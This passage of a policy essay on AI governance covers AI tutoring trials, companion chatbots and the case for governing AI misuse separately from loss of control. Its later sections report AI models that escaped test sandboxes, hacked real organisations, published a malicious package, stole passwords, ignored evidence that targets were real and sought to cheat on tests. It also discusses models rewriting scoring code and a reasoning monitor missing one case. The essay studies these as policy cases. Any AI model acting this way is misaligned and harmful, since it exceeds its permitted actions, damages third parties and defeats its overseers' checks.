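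In Tennessee, students practised on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead stresses a gain of 0.14 SD, but that estimate is for a full year of active participation in the whole programme and provides little evidence about the AI's effect.

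The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to the chatbot lowered grades and sharply reduced participation on the course website. But only about 15% of students with access ever used it, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. If the users alone accounted for a drop of 0.37 SD, each would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37/0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Something else must explain most of the drop. Instructors may have taught differently once they had the chatbot, or the 15 instructors who got it may have been stricter graders than the 15 who didn't. Across all courses the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, and the evidence for it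 was weaker. The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors finished the term with the chatbot set to guide students instead of answering them directly.

So the trials differ mainly in what students did with the AI. A related trial in Tennessee, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that how students use AI matters. Its most encouraging results came when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which gave them a reason to use the help.

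### Bans, supervised use and examinations

None of these trials tested a ban. A one-year pause seems reasonable for young children, since schools lose little by delaying tools with so little evidence behind them. AI's effects can also depend on a child's age and the skill they are learning, according to a Harvard resource based on 5,000 studies (Langreo, 2026, *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*). That is a reason to treat older students separately, as New York does, rather than apply a single rule, as Los Angeles does. But a district learns nothing from a pause unless it gathers evidence in the meantime. Either city could use a lottery, as suggested earlier for cybersecurity grants, to decide which schools try supervised AI lessons.

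Where schools allow AI, it makes sense for teachers to choose the task and stay involved. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that teachers in Arizona assigned problems on a mathematics website with an AI tutor, and that half of 6,000 middle school students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a later test, though they may already have been more interested in mathematics.

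Whether or not a school bans AI, its exams need to change, because take-home work no longer shows what a student can do alone. One study in the Stanford review used 3.2 million answers from an online mathematics course. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, their odds of answering that kind of problem correctly fell by about 25% compared with problems harder to paste. For a student who used to get 80% right (odds of 4 to 1), that is a drop to 75% (3 to 1).

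Schools can therefore base more of a student's grade on supervised work and treat homework as practice. Short, frequent tests would reveal the problem before the end of the year. Oral examinations are harder to fake, but giving 120 students ten minutes each takes 20 hours of a teacher's time. This still seems better than relying on software to detect AI writing, which will sometimes flag honest students' work.

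### Do companion chatbots make people lonelier?

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or confidant, and many people use general chatbots in the same way. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The effects of use over weeks or months are less clear.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. These differences mattered fairly little on average. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The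 trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all is good or bad.

Later trials had mixed results. Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that people grew attached to chatbots designed to seek a relationship, but showed no clear gain in well-being after a month. Walker and colleagues describe two trials with more favourable results. In one, with 486 US undergraduates, those given an AI well-being app for six weeks became less lonely than those who got only the usual support, but showed no clear improvement in depression, anxiety or stress. In the other, with 134 students, those who talked to AI companions for two weeks became more socially confident than those who kept a journal. Both tools were built to help people, whereas a commercial app may earn more when users stay longer. Another study by De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to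 popular companion apps, the apps used guilt or other emotional pressure to try to keep them in more than a third of cases.

An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial the size of Fang's would include about one such person on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people seriously harmed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure the harm it causes, but it does show how many people a bad response could reach. Several families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers died by suicide. A lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death,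 but the conversations it makes public can show where safeguards failed.

### Crisis protocols, reminders and age limits

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is meant largely to protect these vulnerable users. Companies that run companion chatbots must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

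Crisis protocols have the clearest purpose, but they are hard to get right. McBain and colleagues (2025) tested three leading chatbots on questions about suicide and found them fairly consistent on the questions with the highest and lowest risk but inconsistent on those in between. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, the kind people have with companion chatbots. From July 2027, California will require companies to report their crisis referrals each year. A rise in referrals could mean better detection or more people in distress, so the state will also need independent tests.

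Reminders that a chatbot is a machine look much weaker. Most people who use a companion app already know this, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that knowing it doesn't make the chatbot's messages less persuasive. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that reminders could even deepen an isolated person's distress. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night might never see California's reminder. New York State requires similar reminders for adults, and China proposed one after two hours of continuous use. A rule against manipulative goodbyes would address the companies' incentives more directly.

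Age limits are the strictest measure. Character.AI, a popular AI companion company, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, proposed banning AI companions for minors. Limits are easy to justify for sexual role-play, but there is little evidence on whether a complete ban would make teenagers better off. A ban would also be easy to evade. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose sharply in the download charts.

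### Privacy, free choice and access to help

To enforce an age limit, a company has to check adults' ages too. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, many of them submitted to settle disputes about age. An outside service could confirm that someone is over 18 without telling the chatbot company who they are, and then delete their documents. SB 243 doesn't require age checks, because it protects only users a company knows are minors, but this gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

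Crisis protocols raise a different privacy problem, because software has to scan intimate conversations for signs of danger. People may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will call the police. Alerting someone else is far more intrusive than showing the user a crisis number, so a company should need much stronger evidence of danger before alerting anyone.

Adults can also fairly object that their friendships, even with AI companions, are none of the government's business. SB 243 is mostly consistent with this view, since it lets adults talk to any companion for as long as they like. The objection has less force when an app pressures people to stay, and even less for children.

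The objection about access to help is harder to answer. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide (Maples and colleagues, 2024). These are self-reports with no comparison group, but a rule that made chatbots end every conversation about suicide could leave someone with nobody to talk to. A better protocol would keep the conversation going while offering a way to reach a person. In a randomised trial, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression while staff monitored its messages (Heinz and colleagues, 2025). An age limit on companions could exempt services tested in this way, much as New York's school rules exempt assistive technology, so that a teenager who can't confide in her family can still get help.

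## Should misuse and disruption be governed separately from loss of control?

Some measures against misuse and disruption, such as refund rules, wage insurance and supervised exams, would do nothing about an AI system that nobody can stop. This seems to support giving loss of control its own laws and agency. Other measures help with both problems. In 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them, and the victims needed much the same help as the victims of any hacker. People who argue about separation often don't say whether they want to separate the analysis, the laws, the agencies or the budgets, and a good argument for splitting one of these may not justify splitting another.

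### Different remedies and uneven evidence

The simplest argument for governing them separately is that different causes call for different remedies. In the hospital example, the criminal, the uninvited AI agent and the layoffs of clerks would each need a different response, and a single agency responsible for all three may handle each of them badly.

The evidence on misuse and loss of control differs too. Britain has years of payment data on fraud, whereas Uuk and colleagues had to judge loss of control mostly from experiments in artificial settings. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether the result would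 hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and classed a study as speculative if it failed on any of these points.

Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", meaning the evidence points towards the property but has serious weaknesses. Self-copying was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to recognise what they are and where they are running. One experiment shows why the ratings were low. Models that had learned to exploit loopholes in easy tasks went on to rewrite the code that scored them. However, they did so less than 1% of the time, and their training may have no equivalent in ordinary development.

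Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for loss of control as weakly plausible, which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The rating covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models that broke into real systems a year later.

Anyone who requires equally good evidence for every risk will always rank loss of control last, because researchers can't responsibly release a system to find out whether it will copy itself across the internet. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust their standards of evidence and fund better tests, without taking resources from better-documented risks. The evidence on misuse is also uneven. Fraud happens every day, but the best trial on biological weapons gave novices harmless stand-in tasks, and nobody wants real attacks to supply better data. The quality of evidence differs more between common and rare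 harms than between misuse and loss of control.

A simple split between loss of control and everything else also groups together some very different disputes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes when discussing extinction or jobs, but more about values and definitions when discussing AI companions. For example, one guest didn't dispute another's figures showing that chatbots reduced loneliness, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good. Better data could help settle the argument about jobs, but not the one about companions. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that analysing companionship separately from jobs is at least as important as analysing jobs separately from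 loss of control.

### Can society adapt to a system it can't stop?

Toner favours adaptation as a response to misuse partly because people have done it so often. Criminals have always acquired better tools, and their targets have changed their habits and defences in response. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience with them. A bank that falls for a new scam can change its checks the following month, but there may be no second attempt if an AI system resists correction. A government used to watching for fraud and repairing the damage afterwards could therefore wrongly take the same approach to loss of control. This is probably the best argument for analysing the risks separately.

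Some preparation is still possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that even a very capable system needs data centres, networks and electricity, which people can learn to cut off quickly. Under its proposals, if a system is working against its overseers, officials would take increasingly drastic steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down power. If several systems are interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, automatic circuit breakers would stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

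These plans overlap with preparations for ordinary attacks. A hospital that can run for a week without its network after a ransomware attack can also do so if the government shuts the network down. Gruetzemacher adds that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand one.

But nobody has tried such a shutdown, and the plan doesn't address how people would notice the danger in time. A contained system might also have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. Resilience seems useful against loss of control that people could reverse, even if only with great difficulty. Toner's doubt still applies to cases they couldn't reverse, where safety depends almost entirely on prevention.

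### Misuse as a respectable reason

Toner also suspects that some people who call for restrictions in the name of stopping terrorists are at least as worried about AI taking over. They cite misuse as what Toner calls a "fig leaf", because terrorism sounds more respectable than a machine takeover. This can backfire. Limits on who can train the most advanced models might slow a dangerous race between developers. But as explained earlier, they wouldn't hold back terrorists for long, so someone who hears only about terrorists will reasonably conclude that the limits would fail.

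When Toner presses such people, many turn out to want something milder, such as a delay of a year or two before developers publish new capabilities. Asking for that from the start could have made the argument calmer.

A measure can honestly have two justifications, though. One senator might support better protection for model weights because she fears terrorists and another because he fears a runaway system, and neither has to persuade the other. Supporters can correct a misleading justification by stating the real one, which doesn't require a separate law or agency. Legislators can ask supporters whether they would still want a measure if the risk they cite disappeared. Anyone who says yes has another reason and should explain it. A single bill could justify each power separately and set different expiry dates if one risk is likely to pass sooner.

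### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Attention, money and talent are limited, so a hearing about extinction may replace one about deepfakes. Critics add that focusing on hypothetical future systems suits technology companies, which would rather not discuss the harm their products are doing now. If the critics are right, separate budgets would stop more dramatic risks from drawing money away from the victims of present harm.

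*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, others still read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

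News about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

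This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs, but it provides little evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk higher, but a committee with 20 hearing days can't spend 15 on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A few minutes of reading also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

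There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction has drawn institutions' attention away from present harms, and what exists is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered fraud, bias and job displacement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Congress has since made it a crime to publish deepfake nudes, and by early December 2026 it had passed no comparable law on loss of control. None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, but it is hard to find a case where that talk clearly prevented funding or legislation on a present harm.

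Separation also has drawbacks, which are already visible in research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which includes robustness and loss of control, or AI ethics, which deals more with fairness and present harm. The two fields published almost the same number of papers, so neither obviously crowded out the other. But although both study how to understand opaque models and how people can supervise them, 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Separate agencies could easily repeat each other's work in the same way.

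### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The break-in described earlier, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026, illustrates the case against separation. Hugging Face said it matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to KQED. They had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

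For those five days, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was a criminal's agent or one that nobody had sent. The intruder needed the same skills in either case, and the defenders had to respond in the same way.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

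| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and carried on |
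| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth |

Anthropic first called the July cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about where they were. In September it changed its assessment, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

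None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still switch the models off. The models also kept to the task of finding the hidden text and didn't try to conceal what they had done. But in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, and this one can't be blamed on a configuration error. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

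Defenders of separation can answer that two risks can share a capability and still differ. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models were presumably no worse at hacking. They used their skills less often when they shouldn't have, and a test of whether a model could help a criminal wouldn't measure that difference. Anthropic's own testing had never included an exercise that gave mixed evidence of being real and had no permitted solution. A single capability test can serve both risks, but it should be paired with a test of what the model does when nobody has asked it to attack a real target.

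### Reporting, locks and laboratory equipment

Some policy instruments work against both misuse and loss of control. DNA suppliers can screen an order whether a terrorist or an AI system placed it. Strong security around a model's weights makes it harder for a spy to steal them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. According to Fortune, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It would be wasteful for two agencies to write separate rules for the same safeguards.

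In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, a safeguard against misuse would have worked better than one built to catch a misbehaving model. The company estimates that the classifiers on its Fable 5 model, which look for hacking by customers, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. A newer monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated the situation as one.

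Incident reporting should be the easiest policy tool to share between misuse and loss of control, but in 2026 it mostly failed. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. For catastrophic risk, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legal research group LawAI is less certain, calling it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the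 AI law it once fought*.

The EU has a similar gap. Its code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI filed a report about a separate incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended and causes no proven harm.

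This supports the reply that shared instruments still need separate triggers. For fraud, it makes sense to count losses, because a scam that takes no money is minor. For loss of control, reports of near misses are the most useful, because a developer can still fix the model after one. Air safety investigators study near collisions for the same reason. The same office could receive both kinds of report, as long as unauthorised access by a model must be reported even if nobody can put a price on the damage.

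Security also has to prevent both theft of a model and escape by the model itself. A thief has to break in from outside, but the model is already running on the developer's computers and may have legitimate access to many of them, so security designed only against thieves could fail to stop it from escaping.

### When a more obedient model obeys criminals

Separate agencies could also undo each other's work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma about hypothetical future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may seek power, which is useful for almost any goal, and people could lose control of the AI. But if it faithfully pursues human goals, the people who command it could gain more power than anyone has ever had. Better alignment could therefore remove an obstacle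 to tyranny, because a would-be dictator can't do much with a system that won't follow orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the first half of this dilemma. The first is that seizing power takes resources, so a system might do better by concentrating on its actual task. They reply that a vastly superior system might gain power easily and could pursue its task at the same time. The second is that AI may act from a bundle of learned habits, with no single goal to maximise. But training keeps useful habits, and seeking power might be one of them. They conclude that the danger is credible, without claiming that it has been established.

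A simpler version of the trade-off could affect ordinary agents. A hypothetical agent might carry out a million tasks for honest users and 1,000 for criminals.

| | Honest tasks in which the agent oversteps | Criminal tasks it completes | Total harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| More obedient version | 10 | 500 | 510 |

An agency that dealt only with loss of control would report a 90% improvement even though harmful tasks had risen by 70%. If it also counted crimes, it would see that rise and ask for better refusals before release.

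The trade-off isn't inevitable, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept, though they think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Much depends on whom the model obeys. If it follows its developer's ban on hacking, it will refuse a criminal's request, and the developer can make that refusal harder to get around. Some improvements help with both risks. For example, a less reckless version of Mythos 5 would be safer in a test and probably less useful to a gang. But if the wrongdoer is the developer, or a government that has taken control of it, a model that obeys its developer perfectly offers no protection, and the remedy has to come from courts, auditors and divided authority inside the company.

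The trade-off in the 2026 incidents is easier to fix. Anthropic ran its models without their usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, which it needs to know to prevent misuse. Those safeguards would have stopped the break-ins. A rule that required such tests but not a sealed environment would reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of loss of control.

### Could gradual disruption end in lost control?

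The last argument against separation is that societal disruption might be an early stage of loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could do most of what people do, institutions would have less reason to look after them. The effects could reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs staff could use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that no longer depends on income tax could more easily ignore the people who used to pay it. People as a whole could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power, even if each decision to use AI was sensible for whoever made it.

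The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. A country might enter a financial crisis with voters who no longer trust recordings, hospitals that keep getting hacked and many unemployed graduates. An agency looking only for dangerous models would have no reason to anticipate such a collapse.

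The usual reply is that the chain is long and could break at many points. US unemployment is still low, and voters can still remove governments that neglect them. Even if the argument is right, the remedies at each stage are mostly policies on jobs, competition and public institutions. Testing whether a model lies to its developers would do little to preserve workers' bargaining power. If officials treated the whole problem as loss of control, they might assign it to engineers who know little about labour markets.

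Gruetzemacher's scheme has this weakness because it counts gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, for which the recommended response is a circuit breaker. A circuit breaker suits trading systems that malfunction within seconds, but it suits the hospital's bed-assignment system much less. By the fifth year, the people who used to assign beds have left, and switching the system off would leave the wards in chaos. The hospital would do better to assign beds by hand one day a month so that some staff still know how, which would also help after a ransomware attack.

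Disruption policy needs someone to watch for the long-term loss of human influence. Existing ministries could do this without becoming AI safety agencies. A labour ministry could track the share of national income that goes to wages, and a health ministry could check which services could still run without AI.

### Who does the work in the US, South Korea and the EU

The three governments divide the work differently.

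| | Misuse | Societal disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI and prosecutors; FTC for intimate images; CAISI tests models for hacking and weapons risks | Labor Department, states and school districts | No single regulator; state laws such as SB 53 |
| South Korea | Police for crimes; AI Safety Institute studies the risk | Mostly other ministries | The same institute studies it; the science ministry enforces safety duties |
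| European Union | AI Office for the largest risks; national police for ordinary crime | Mostly national governments | AI Office |

The United States divides governance of these risks the most. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This gives CAISI a clear job but leaves loss of control largely to company promises and state laws. After the Hugging Face attack, California's emergency office decided there was no reportable incident, while Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Several states could ask a company overlapping questions without any of them having the staff to examine a frontier model.

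South Korea combines more of this work. Its AI Safety Institute, opened in November 2024, is responsible for studying technical failures, human misuse and loss of control together. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers both labels on AI-generated content and safety duties for the largest models, under the science ministry. A combined body can notice when a measure against one risk makes another worse. But the Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. A large company could decide to ignore the rules, which would make the coordination less useful.

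The EU analyzes several severe risks together and adds much stronger powers. Its AI Office oversees how companies manage the four systemic risks in the code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Captain Compliance, *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*). The Hugging Face attack involved both loss of control and hacking, and in the EU the same office is responsible for both.

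Yet the EU's rules had a gap in the same place as California's. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the AI Act's exemption for testing before release, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible had never been released. A divided system and a combined one could therefore both miss the same attack, and reorganising the agencies would not have helped, because the rules in each were designed around released products or proven harm. It is also too early to say which arrangement prevents more harm, since most of these powers are less than a year old and the countries differ in many other ways.

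### One incident, separate questions

A middle position is to analyse the risks separately but use the same institutions and tools to manage them. The *International AI Safety Report* is already organised this way, with separate chapters on each kind of risk followed by common ones on safeguards and resilience. A government could similarly have one office to receive incident reports, one set of secure computers for testing models and one set of security rules, all used by separate teams that ask different questions and apply different standards of evidence. California has made a small start, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page tells AI developers how to report critical safety incidents to the state.

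The Mythos 5 case shows how this could work. During its exercise, the model found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To open an account, it needed an email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number to register one, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from the company to get into one of its databases.

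| Who acts | What they do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI and the affected organisations | Remove the package and replace stolen passwords | Their systems are under attack, whatever the cause |
| Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise | Stop the tests, close the internet connection and warn the victims | They were running the model |
| Shared incident office | Records the case, warns other developers and checks that victims know | A model entered outside systems without permission |
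| Loss-of-control team | Tests whether the model would do it again, and whether it is safe to release | It carried on despite evidence that the targets were real |
| Misuse team | Tests whether a customer could get the released model to do the same | A criminal could use the same skills |
| Prosecutors | Look for intent or criminal negligence | Unexpected behaviour by AI is not in itself a crime by the company |
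| Labour and education officials | Nothing | The incident has no bearing on jobs or schools |

Some of this happened without a shared office. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem, and contacted the affected organisations four days later. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. But Anthropic chose to search, publish and give METR access. Another company could have done none of this, and the security company might then never have learned who had its passwords.

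A shared office could make those steps compulsory for any developer whose model enters someone else's system, even if the model is unreleased. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that reporting an incident to the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies would be less afraid to report to the shared office if it had the same rule.

If a criminal had published the package, the first few hours would have looked the same. After that, the misuse team would have traced the account and passed it to the police, and the loss-of-control team would have had little to do. But there was no criminal, and the most important work was finding out why the model carried on.

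The two teams could still disagree. The misuse team would want developers to keep testing models without safeguards, because otherwise nobody would know how much the models could help a criminal. The loss-of-control team would point out that such a test caused the break-in. The office they both report to could let the tests continue but require someone other than the developer to confirm first that the test environment cannot reach the internet.
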